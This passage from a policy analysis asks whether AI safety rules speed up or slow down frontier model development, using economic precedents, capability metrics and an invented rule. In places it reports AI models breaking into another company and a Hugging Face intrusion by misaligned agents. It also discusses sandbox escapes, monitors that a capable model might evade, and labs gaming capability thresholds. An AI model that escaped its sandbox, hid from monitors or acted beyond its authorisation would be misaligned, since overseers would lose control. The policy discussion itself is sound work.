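| New drugs | Proof of safety and effectiveness | Choice of project, speed of trials | Fewer new drugs, pressure on reviewers |
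| Structural biology | No minimum quality | Time spent on each structure | Lower quality where rivalry is strongest |

Rivalry clearly moved to another field in two cases, airlines and capped deposits, and both involved price controls. Those controls probably helped cause the shift. Fixed fares kept the profit on each extra passenger high, which gave airlines both a reason to compete for passengers in other ways and the money to do it. Safety floors, by contrast, usually lower the profit on each extra customer. Suppose Alder earns 100 from each customer and spends 60 on serving them. If a law kept its price at 120, each customer won with a faster release would bring in 60 instead of 40. If a law instead required monitoring that cost 5 per customer, and Alder couldn't raise its price, each new customer would bring in only 35, so Alder would have less reason to race for customers.

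A test that every new model has to pass discourages frequent releases in particular, just as a charge on each flight would have led airlines to run fewer flights. Alder might respond by putting more work into each model, but releasing models more often would mean paying for more tests.

A safety floor could resemble the old airline rules if it also protected labs from competition. Jordan found that the Board had kept fares high and shielded established airlines from new ones. If compliance became so expensive that no newcomer could enter, the existing labs could charge more, and each customer would be worth more to them. They might spend the extra profit on larger training runs, as airlines spent theirs on planes. A floor that applies only above a certain revenue or training size, as the current American laws do, is less likely to have this effect.

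The evidence on true safety floors is limited because most of it comes from services that change slowly, where nobody was racing to invent a much better product. The main exception is the drug industry, where fewer new products appeared after the standard became stricter. None of these studies found that a safety floor made an industry innovate faster, but only Peltzman's was designed to look for that effect.

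## What the record of AI development shows so far

AI models have improved faster since the first common rules took effect, but most of the speed-up either began before those rules or reached labs at different times. The safety requirements that have visibly changed a lab's pace were ones the lab set for itself, and they slowed it down.

### Rules and pace side by side

Four public measures are relevant to the pace of AI development. The first is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI. The second is the time horizon, measured by the nonprofit METR, which is the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. The third is pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of training, so lower is better. The fourth is the time between model releases.

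| When | Rules | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | None of the current duties apply | Epoch's index starts rising about twice as fast |
| August–October 2025 | EU duties begin, without enforcement; California passes SB 53 | Anthropic's progress roughly doubles from October |
| January–February 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | OpenAI's loss starts falling seven times as fast |
| August–September 2026 | EU enforcement begins; six companies sign the White House accord | OpenAI slows one model and holds back another |
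| November 2026 | No new rule | Record index score; time horizons double every 3.6 months |

The index began rising faster well before the rules. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability. On three of them, including the index and METR's time horizons, the best fit was two straight lines, one for older models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before answering. Labs began releasing reasoning models in 2024, and progress among them was two to three times as fast as among older models.

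By Epoch's estimate, the best score on the index has risen about 14 points a year since then. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, five points above GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had launched about two months earlier. At that rate, a five-point gain would take a little over four months. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, call the jump notable but warn that it is one data point. The scores also change after publication. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, put Astra at 166, and by November Epoch listed it at 169.

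The growth rate of time horizons did not clearly change in 2026. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, or grow tenfold each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already found tenfold yearly growth using older models. It also forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, which hadn't happened by November. METR has since changed its tasks, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable.

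OpenAI's pretraining loss fits much better with the claim that floors intensify the race, at least in its timing. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed 13 models that OpenAI had tested on a fixed sample of its own code. The logarithm of perplexity, a standard form of the loss, fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. The decline sped up one month after SB 53 took effect.

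A month is too short for the law to have caused the break, though. gw (2026), in the LessWrong thread *gw's Shortform*, cites outside estimates that the largest training runs take three to four months. OpenAI must therefore have planned its early-2026 model in 2025. According to gw, OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem and applied two years of research at once. Greg Brockman described the model released around March in similar terms. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but it would explain the break without any change in rivalry.

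The break may also be weak evidence about overall capability. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), neither Epoch's index nor METR's own index shows the same break. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use additional output. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz adds that OpenAI tested on a small amount of text and that a change in how its models split text into tokens may have affected the early scores.

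Release intervals give a mixed picture.

| Lab | 2025 | Autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, 14 weeks; GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2, 4 weeks | GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, about 10 weeks |
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5, 8 weeks | Claude Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, about 6 weeks |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, about 8 months | Four models in 7 weeks, by Artificial Analysis's count |

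Only Google DeepMind has clearly sped up, and releasing several related models close together is partly a choice about packaging. The race at the top is close, as it was before. In October, Gemini 4 Argon tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 166, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that Google was closer to the frontier than at any time since February.

Test scores may exaggerate all of this. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with data on how OpenAI's staff use AI in their own research. On 1 September, the benchmark-based estimate of the length of task a model completes 80 percent of the time was 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes. Naam discusses the objection that some of the internal tasks may have been impossible. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*,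 found that neither model met Epoch's standard for an employee. If labs compete hardest over scores that outsiders can see, fiercer rivalry would raise those scores more than it would raise useful ability.

### Why the acceleration doesn't prove the claim

The rules took effect on the same dates for every large lab, so a speed-up they caused should appear across the industry at roughly the same time, but the labs sped up at different times. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024 by a pseudonymous writer, separates the index by company. OpenAI's slope roughly doubled in 2024 and Anthropic's in late 2025, with no second speed-up at OpenAI. nostalgebraist suspects that both labs gained from the same technique, large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, and that Anthropic did so later.

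METR gives a different explanation for Anthropic's faster progress. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), drawing on internal data and interviews, estimates that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times (summarised in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). METR attributes most of the increase to AI doing research, and its guess at the share is "perhaps ≈80%" (quoted in Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*).

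If Anthropic's pace rose from 100 to 200 and AI accounts for 80 of the extra 100, only 20 is left for chips, staff and any effect of the rules combined. But some of the 80 could itself be a response to rivalry, since a lab that wanted to race harder would put more computing power into automated research. METR's estimate therefore makes faster progress weaker evidence that the law is harmful, but it doesn't rule out the law as a cause.

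The headline figure also has less evidence behind it than it appears to. Anthropic redacted most of what METR found informative. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew the published chart and found that it also fits quite well with a one-off jump followed by progress about 1.6 times as fast as before.

Google DeepMind has given conflicting accounts of how much AI speeds up its own progress. In October 2026, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, the lab reported no significant speed-up, although AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The lab credited Gemini 4 Argon's unusually good score to more computing power and organisational investment. However, in an interview published on 29 November and reported by The News International, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called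 AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. The effect may have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may count kinds of help that the October report left out. Unless outsiders know how much of the lab's progress came from AI, they can't work out how much was due to a law.

More computing power also kept progress going, but it doesn't explain a new acceleration well. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Anthropic's chief science officer says in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that better algorithms have contributed more to recent gains than computing power has.

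According to Kaplan's post, Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, California's threshold. If Kaplan's count includes later fine-tuning, as California's does, SB 53 did not require a transparency report on most of those models. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it publishes to meet Californian and European requirements, also describes some of the company's practices as going beyond the law. Rules that require less than the leading labs already do can't have removed much of the difference between those labs.

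### Safety requirements that slowed a lab

The best evidence that safety requirements delay releases comes from OpenAI. On 28 September 2026 it held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, according to a Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. In *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, Beaumont (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against unauthorised behaviour. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, so customers waited at most about seven weeks longer for an improved model.

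OpenAI announced the decision a day before technology executives met President Trump to discuss AI, when it had good reason to want to appear careful. But giving up a planned release in a close race was a real sacrifice. In *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, OpenAI says that stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

OpenAI's monitoring system checks every token, which takes extra computing power for as long as it runs. It is meant to raise an alarm within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reports that OpenAI now requires it for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as Sol, an earlier model, and since 7 August has applied it whenever Astra uses tools. At an overhead of 20 percent, a ten-week training run takes twelve weeks on the same chips. A lab whose computing power doubled every nine months would need a little over two months of growth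 to make up the difference, or less if it monitored only some of its work.

Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that when the company paused training in August, it shifted resources towards safety. Those resources came at least partly from capability research. In the calculations based on Gan's model, a floor slows development when safety work draws resources from capability research. OpenAI was also short of chips for customers. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that heavy use of Astra led the company to stop new sign-ups for its $200 subscription. A shortage like that could reduce what the company loses by pausing training, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers.

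These delays show that a demanding requirement can slow a leading lab even when the lab could have used the time to pull ahead. They don't show how a uniform floor works, because each affected only one lab. OpenAI acted under its own policy after its models had broken into another company, and its rivals did not have to follow. Government pressure outside the safety laws also affected one lab at a time. In June the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6, with officials approving access customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026).

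### Speed that squeezed safety work

The best-documented cases of haste come from before California's law took effect:

- **May 2024:** OpenAI compressed the safety tests of GPT-4o into a single week before its launch, the Washington Post reported that July. The company said the launch had been stressful for its staff but that it had not cut corners.
- **March 2025:** Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March and published its first model card, the document that describes a model and its safety tests, on 16 April. Google called the March version experimental.
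- **April 2025:** OpenAI gave testers days to assess its newest models, according to the Financial Times. Testers of GPT-4 had had six months. OpenAI said that automation had made its tests more efficient.
- **July 2025:** xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July and published a model card about six weeks later.

The Financial Times also quoted a GPT-4 tester who said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only two months into testing. A test lasting days could miss such capabilities unless automation finds them faster. But a short test can still be a good one, and a late document doesn't prove that the company skipped the work.

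These cases suggest that several leading labs were cutting corners in ways a floor could prevent, which supports the claim that a floor restrains the race. SB 53 requires a report no later than the release of a covered model, so late reports should have become rarer after January 2026. As an easy first check on the law, anyone could count late reports from public dates. Testing time is harder to check, because the law doesn't require companies to disclose how many days their testers had.

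### A study that could settle the matter

A good test needs a rule that changes what labs do, such as a requirement to give outside testers eight weeks of access before release. Researchers would compare covered labs with similar uncovered labs for about two years before and after the rule begins. Suppose the covered labs gained 14 index points a year before the rule and 20 after it, while the others went from 12 to 17. The covered labs sped up by 6 points a year and the others by 5, so the estimated effect of the rule would be 1 point a year, not 6.

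Uncovered developers could include companies below a revenue threshold or labs that don't offer models where the rule applies. Researchers would need four kinds of outcome:

- each lab's research share and safety share, month by month;
- test scores and pretraining loss for internal as well as public models, dated by when training finished;
- the days between the end of training and release, and how many of them went to testing;
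- the reasons that recruits and customers give for choosing a lab, collected without the lab seeing the answers.

Loss alone wouldn't be enough to measure capability. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but index scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Release dates would also mislead, because they include the time compulsory testing takes.

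The pattern across labs would reveal more than the average, because the competing explanations predict changes in different places. In terms of the invented labs, where Alder already meets the floor and the other two don't:

| Main effect of the floor | Alder | Birch and Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| Displaces rivalry over safety | Raises its research share | Change little |
| Stops corner-cutting | Changes little, or slows because it fears its rivals less | Test longer and release later |
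| Makes haste less dangerous, as in Gan's model | Changes little | Raise their research shares |

Labs hold most of the necessary data and have shown that they can share it. Anthropic let METR see training metrics, the computing power used in each area of training, and scores for unreleased models. It then redacted much of this to avoid helping competitors. Pachocki (2026) acknowledges in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that publishing OpenAI's loss also gave rivals a clearer picture of its position, but judges shared safety measures more urgent. Sharing data for a study could carry less commercial risk if researchers had confidential access and waited a year or more to publish results for individual labs.

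The small number of labs would be the hardest problem to fix. Suppose there are six covered and six uncovered labs, and each lab's yearly gain typically shifts by 5 points between periods for reasons unrelated to the rule. The margin of error would be about 6 points either way. With a trend of 14 points a year, the study could detect the rule's effect only if it changed the pace by roughly 40 percent. The speed-up in Gan's model under a 25 percent safety share, from 18 months to 16, is only about 12 percent. A smaller response might be visible in monthly research shares, since a lab can change its budget long before the effect appears in a new model.

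The comparison group could also respond to the rule. If covered labs slow down by three months and uncovered labs, under less pressure, slow down by one, the study would find an effect of two months instead of three. Labs may start adjusting when a legislature passes a law rather than when it takes effect, so researchers would have to exclude the months in between from the "before" period. A lab that can build a leading model with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations can also partly choose whether a rule based on that threshold covers it.

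Comparing covered and uncovered labs also requires that they were on similar paths beforehand, but OpenAI and Anthropic sped up more than a year apart even though the same rules applied to both. A regulator with enough staff to examine only half of all new models in depth during the first year could avoid much of this problem by choosing which ones to examine at random, after each lab had finished training. Comparing the chosen models with the rest would show how much an examination delays a release and whether it leads the lab to start its next training run sooner.

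## Which terms make a floor slow or speed development

Until someone runs such a study, anyone drafting a floor has to judge from its terms how it will affect speed. The most important are when a lab has to do the safety work, whether the required level rises over time, whether the public learns who exceeds it, and how much compliance costs a small lab.

### Waiting for approval or working in parallel

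A safety requirement can be a gate, which a lab must pass before taking its next step, or a parallel duty, which it can fulfill while development continues. California's transparency report is closer to a parallel duty, because a lab can write it while finishing the model.

How much a safety review slows development depends on when it happens as well as how long it takes. Suppose a developer, Birch, trains each model for six months and a safety review takes two. If the review comes before release, Birch can train its next model while it waits. Customers get every model two months later, but Birch still finishes one every six months. If the review comes before each training run, and Birch has to study the previous model before it can prepare for the review, Birch finishes a model every eight months. After two years, Birch has finished four models if reviews come before release and three if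 they come before training.

Even a training gate may delay progress by much less than the wait itself, because research continues. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks but kept its other research going. Lifland (2026) reports in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the AI Futures Project's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days. Lifland considers this a slight underestimate. Presumably the researchers use the wait to improve the methods for the postponed run.

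### Safety cases for training runs

The most detailed proposal for a training gate, OpenAI's from September 2026, relies on safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the practice to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies it to decisions about developing a model as well as releasing one.

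Suppose Alder plans a training run in which a model learns to attack simulated computer networks. Its safety case mainly claims that the model won't reach a real network undetected. This rests on two smaller claims, that the sandbox (a sealed-off computer environment) will hold and that monitors will catch the model if it escapes. As evidence, Alder reports how often hired testers broke out and how often the monitors noticed. If the sandbox has a 2 percent chance of failing during the run and the monitors miss 5 percent of escapes, the chance of an undetected escape is 0.1 percent. But a reviewer could object that a model clever enough to escape would also be better than the testers at hiding from the monitors. Alder would then have to find new evidence or change its safeguards.

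*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, summarises OpenAI's published guidelines for AI training safety. Under the guidelines, a safety case covers the model's alignment training, the sandbox and live monitoring. A colleague then looks for weaknesses in the argument and writes a dissent report, which the training team has to answer. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can veto the training run. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

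The single veto can stop more flawed cases than a majority vote. If three reviewers each had a 30 percent chance of spotting and rejecting a flawed case, at least one would reject it 66 percent of the time, but a majority would reject it only 22 percent of the time. This assumes the reviewers judge independently, which is doubtful for executives who all want the next model.

The guidelines also apply after training starts. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. If someone finds a flaw that could invalidate the safety case, OpenAI has to begin pausing every affected run. 卜 notes that these requirements could lengthen training and raise costs.

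A gate slows a lab only when the safety work takes longer than the rest of its preparation. If Alder needs eight weeks to prepare its chips and data and six to write the safety case, it loses no time. If the safety case takes ten weeks, Alder loses two weeks, and it can get its next model sooner by hiring more safety researchers. A gate can therefore shift some of the competition over speed toward producing good safety evidence quickly. A parallel duty doesn't do this, because a lab gains nothing by finishing it early.

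Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, thinks such gates are the wrong way to slow AI at present. Westover mainly criticizes gates that only block dangerous deployments, which might stop a lab too late and wouldn't protect methods that a foreign state could steal before the lab had built a dangerous model. These gates would also discourage labs from releasing models or running tests in which a model might misbehave, so the public would know less about what AI can do.

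These objections have less force against a gate before training, especially one that covers the security of research computers, as OpenAI's does. Westover's other main objection, which applies to any safety case, is that nobody yet knows how to show convincingly that a dangerously capable model is safe, so reviewers would have to rely on judgement while under heavy pressure to approve. They might also favour some companies, or block development for so long that an adversary got ahead. If lawmakers can't define what counts as a good enough argument, the gate could become a formality or a ban, depending on who runs the reviewing office.

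A release gate also leaves a lab free to use a new model in its own research. OpenAI applies the risk processes it maintains under Californian and European law to externally deployed models, but only in some cases to internal use. Lehane (2026) writes in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that OpenAI added a compulsory alignment test for Astra before wider internal deployment. A law could require labs to run a similar test.

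Two patterns could reveal a failing gate. If reviewers approve every safety case on the first attempt, either the labs are very good or the review is weak, and testing the reviewers with a few deliberately flawed submissions would show which. If labs' best internal models get further ahead of their public ones after a release gate begins, the gate is delaying customers' access more than development.

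### A fixed level or a rising one

A fixed requirement slows labs less each year. Suppose a law requires tests that take 5 percent of a lab's computing power. If that power grows 2.5-fold a year, the same tests take 2 percent after one year and 0.8 percent after two. The tests may also miss abilities that only newer models have. If the requirement were failing in these ways, regulators would see compliance costs fall and nearly every model pass while serious incidents continued.

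The required safeguards could instead become stricter as capability rises, as they do in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*. This slows the leading labs most, because they cross each threshold first. But suppose safeguards take 4 weeks below a threshold and 12 weeks above it. A lab just below the threshold would then lose 8 weeks by making its model slightly better, so it has a reason to stop short or to test in a way that finds less capability. Many models scoring just under the threshold would suggest that this was happening. Smaller increases in the requirements would help, as would having someone other than the lab measure capability.

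A third option is to require whatever the most careful lab already does. This keeps the floor up to date and at first slows the labs that have to catch up. It also creates a ratchet problem. A lab that finds a better safeguard may soon have to use it on every model, and its rivals may have to adopt it too, so the lab has less reason to look for better safeguards.

Suppose Alder could develop a better monitor for $10 million, and the customers and recruits it attracted would be worth $4 million a year until rivals copied it. If copying took three years, Alder would gain $2 million overall. If the law required every developer to use the monitor after one year, Alder would lose $6 million, so it wouldn't build it. Alder could also build the monitor and keep it secret, which would be worse for everyone else.

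Economic models support part of this worry. Maxwell (1998) finds that standards discourage innovation. Garella (2004) finds that a standard can lead the quality leader to invest less in reducing the cost of quality, even when the standard is slightly below the worst product on the market and no firm has to change anything. McCannon's *Minimum quality standard regulation and entrepreneurial innovation* (2018) finds that when innovation is uncertain, a minimum standard raises the expected quality of the worse product but can lower that of the better one.

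Regulators can also be too accommodating to the leader. In *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards* (Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, 1998), a high-quality firm that commits to its quality level before the regulator acts gets a weaker standard, and society is worse off. This is a reason for caution about safety laws based on policies the leading labs have already written.

None of these models treats safety and capability separately. They suggest that a ratchet would lead to fewer new safeguards, but not necessarily to faster capability gains. Capabilities would advance faster only if Alder moved its safety researchers to capability work, or if better safeguards had been holding up development.

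A gate weakens the ratchet because a better monitor might get Alder through the next review sooner, even if rivals later adopt the monitor. A law could also require a result, such as catching 99 percent of test escapes, and let each lab choose its method. Or it could delay any new safeguard requirement for three years. That would restore Alder's $2 million gain, but the public would wait longer for the other labs to use the monitor. If labs stop publishing new safety methods after a best-practice rule begins, a ratchet may be the cause.

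### Pass marks and public grades

If results are published only as pass or fail, nobody learns that Alder passed by a much wider margin than Birch. Public grades above the minimum would let Alder keep competing on safety, so it would have less reason to compete on speed.

Los Angeles County combined a floor with grades in 1998. Its inspectors already scored restaurants on hygiene and closed any that fell below 60 out of 100 twice in a row. After a television report showed filthy kitchens, the county began issuing cards for restaurant windows, with an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. Cities within the county required restaurants to display the cards at different times. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Jin and Leslie's 2003 study of 13,544 restaurants, uses these differences in timing to help isolate the cards' effects.

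Before the grade cards, restaurants did not earn more when they became cleaner. Once they had to display the cards, revenue rose by 5.7 percent (almost $15,000 a year on average) at restaurants with an A and by 0.7 percent at those with a B, and fell by 1 percent at those with a C. Inspection scores rose by 4.4 points (5.3 percent) where display was compulsory and by 3.25 points where it was voluntary, although some restaurants in the voluntary group may have expected display to become compulsory.

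Jin and Leslie also reported that the cards cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by 20 percent, and dozens of governments later adopted similar grades. But *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) found that this result does not hold up. Southern California had suffered a huge salmonella outbreak before the cards, and illness was falling across the region. Jin and Leslie's method gave the same apparent effect in neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading.

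Jin and Leslie defend their conclusion in a reply, *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), but report that the fall in illness is insignificant compared with the rest of Southern California. The findings on scores and revenue stand, because Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them. So the cards gave restaurants a reason to seek better scores, but it is doubtful whether fewer people fell ill.

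Labs could chase scores in the same way. *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho's earlier study of more than 700,000 inspections in ten places, criticises how governments design and run restaurant grading. It found grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent inspectors in New York. How scores are presented also matters. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores online cut customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12 percent relative to higher-scoring ones.

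Car crash ratings are a closer match for AI, because drivers can't test a car's crash protection themselves. The US government has published crash results for new cars since the late 1970s. Its frontal test ran at 35 miles per hour, while the legally required test ran at 30, so the crash involved about 36 percent more energy. By the late 2000s nearly every car earned four or five stars out of five, so the government made the tests harder. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, added a test in which only a front corner of the car hits a barrier. Only 3 of the first 11 cars earned one of its top two ratings, and carmakers then redesigned many models. The testers could make their tests harder without making the best design compulsory, which avoids much of the ratchet problem.

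A driver benefits personally from a safer car, whereas the buyer of an AI model gains little from a lower risk of catastrophe that everyone shares, and can't verify it anyway. Grades for labs would therefore need to meet several conditions:

- Outside assessors run the same tests at every lab, with access to unreleased models and to staff.
- The assessors don't depend on the labs for income or future jobs.
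- The tests change often and stay secret, so that labs can't train for them and models are less likely to recognise them.
- The top grade is beyond what any lab has yet achieved.
- The grades reach people with a reason to act on them, such as recruits, insurers and government buyers.

Grading labs on their published policies would not be enough. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives seven of twelve companies a zero for involving internal auditors, and finds that vague wording limits what regulators can verify. A lab could improve such a grade by rewriting its policy without changing its practices. Giving outside assessors direct access is more promising. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names four outside organisations that will assess its safeguards and sets protocols for conflicts of interest, conversations with employees and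 publication. But these assessors work under OpenAI's own protocols, and nobody can rank labs fairly until all labs accept comparable examinations.

Grades may also fail to start a contest over safety. Maxwell (2000), in *Minimum quality standards in a horizontally differentiated market*, studies products that become greener at the expense of other things buyers want, and finds that labeling them may not lead to competition over quality. In that case, a well-designed minimum standard can benefit all buyers. If safeguards make a model slower or more likely to refuse requests, labs may accept a lower grade and compete on capability, so grades should supplement a floor, not replace it. Grades would be failing if every lab had the top one, or if they improved without serious incidents becoming rarer.

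### Fixed costs and small labs

A $30 million safety review costs 6 percent of yearly revenue for a lab that earns $500 million, but 0.06 percent for one that earns $50 billion. High fixed costs can therefore drive out small labs or stop new ones from starting, even when the standard is well chosen. *Market Access and Minimum Quality Standards* (Hernán and Kujal, 2004) finds that the best standard for an importing country lets in only the high-quality firm.

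High compliance costs are most likely to remove small labs well behind the frontier. These labs don't set the pace, so the leaders would race each other as before. The leaders could also hire the closed labs' researchers and rent their chips, and without newcomers they might have more money to race with, as the regulated airlines did. So although Gan's model and some others predict less racing when there are fewer rivals, that prediction is a weak reason to favor costs that remove these labs.

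Entrenched incumbents are also dangerous because a government that depends on two labs for its most advanced AI will find it hard to block either lab's model. The lab that closes might also have been the most careful. I would not count on labs leaving the market to slow development, and a law designed to push them out gives large labs a reason to lobby for expensive paperwork.

Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wants the requirements to cover only a handful of well-resourced labs and argues that they should not entrench incumbents. Exempting startups helps, but a sharp threshold only postpones the problem, because a growing lab would face the full cost of compliance just as it became a serious competitor. Duties that grow with the size of a training run and shared, government-funded test tools would make this jump in costs smaller. If labs just below the threshold keep selling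 themselves to larger ones, the jump is probably too large.

### Checking an invented rule

Suppose a legislature proposes this rule:

> No developer may release a model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations until a federal office approves its safety case. If the office does not respond within 60 days, the developer may proceed. Safeguards must match the best in use at any lab, as listed by the office each January. The office will announce only that a model has passed.

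Alder earns $20 billion a year, Birch $5 billion and Cedar $600 million. Each lab trains and releases a new model every six months, and each application costs about $30 million.

| Question | Likely effect of the rule | Sign of failure | Possible amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| What must wait for approval? | Releases come up to 60 days later, but training continues | Internal models pull further ahead of public ones | Require approval before large training runs and wide internal use |
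| Can the office really say no? | An overworked office delays safe models and lets unsafe ones through | Many approvals by silence on day 60 | Require a written decision before a lab proceeds |
| What sets the level? | Cedar slows to catch up, while Alder looks for fewer new safeguards | Labs stop publishing safety methods | Require results, and give inventors a period before others must match them |
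| Who learns about extra safety? | Alder gets no credit for exceeding the list, so speed matters more to it | Alder cuts its safeguards to the listed level | Publish grades from outside assessors |
| Who can afford it? | Costs take 0.3 percent of Alder's revenue, 1.2 percent of Birch's and 10 percent of Cedar's | Cedar sells itself to Alder | Scale fees with training size and share test tools |

As drafted, the rule would delay customers' access to new models by up to two months but barely slow development. It could even speed up Alder, which would lose its safety advantage without having to wait before training. I would first move the gate to before training, because the other amendments do little to slow the next model. A two-month wait before each run would reduce the number of runs labs complete every two years from four to three.

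The silence clause should be removed at the same time. If the gate moved but the clause stayed, a lab could start a dangerous training run because an official was too busy to respond. But when the office must make a decision, it can take far longer than 60 days, so it would need enough staff, and a court would need the power to order the office to decide.

Some of the amendments conflict. Outside assessors cost money, which makes the rule harder on Cedar unless the government pays. Publishing detailed grades could reveal Alder's new safeguard to Birch before the protected period ends, so the assessors should publish how well the safeguard works without explaining how it works. None of the amendments would stop Birch's researchers from improving their algorithms during the two-month wait. Stopping that would require a limit on the research itself.

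## Limiting the pace of development directly

No government had adopted a pace limit by early December 2026, but executives and staff at the leading labs had begun to ask for one.

In 2023, pressure to slow development came mostly from outside the labs. That March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. No leading lab did. Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense then because models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so safety researchers would have had little to study. By the end of July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter asking the US government to support international work on tools for pacing automated AI development, according to *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues,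 2026).

### What the proposals would restrict

In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier lab would give outside evaluators ongoing access comparable to an employee's. Labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, as Parekh (2026) reports in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*. Jensen Huang of Nvidia had spoken against the idea two days earlier.

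Amodei argued for acting now because AI was doing more and more of the work of building the next AI, and because the break-in at Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Under Amodei's November outline for legislation, labs would have to assess risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and the government could block either step. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after finishing a significantly more capable model, a lab also couldn't use that model to make future models more capable. A government agency could lengthen the wait.

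Suppose Birch finishes such a model on 1 March. Its safety researchers may use the model immediately, but its capability researchers have to work with the previous one until at least 30 April. Amodei wants to stop a chain in which each model quickly builds a better one and people lose track of what is happening. The word "significantly" could weaken the rule, because Birch might release ten small improvements and argue that none was significant.

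The last of Amodei's five principles would block training or deployment past certain capability thresholds unless safety and security had improved to match. OpenAI proposed something similar on 30 November. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits would rise as people became more capable and more confident in the safeguards, and a lab would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before exceeding each one. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), OpenAI wants the first check to focus on how well people can monitor a model, but does not specify the threshold or how a lab would pass the check.

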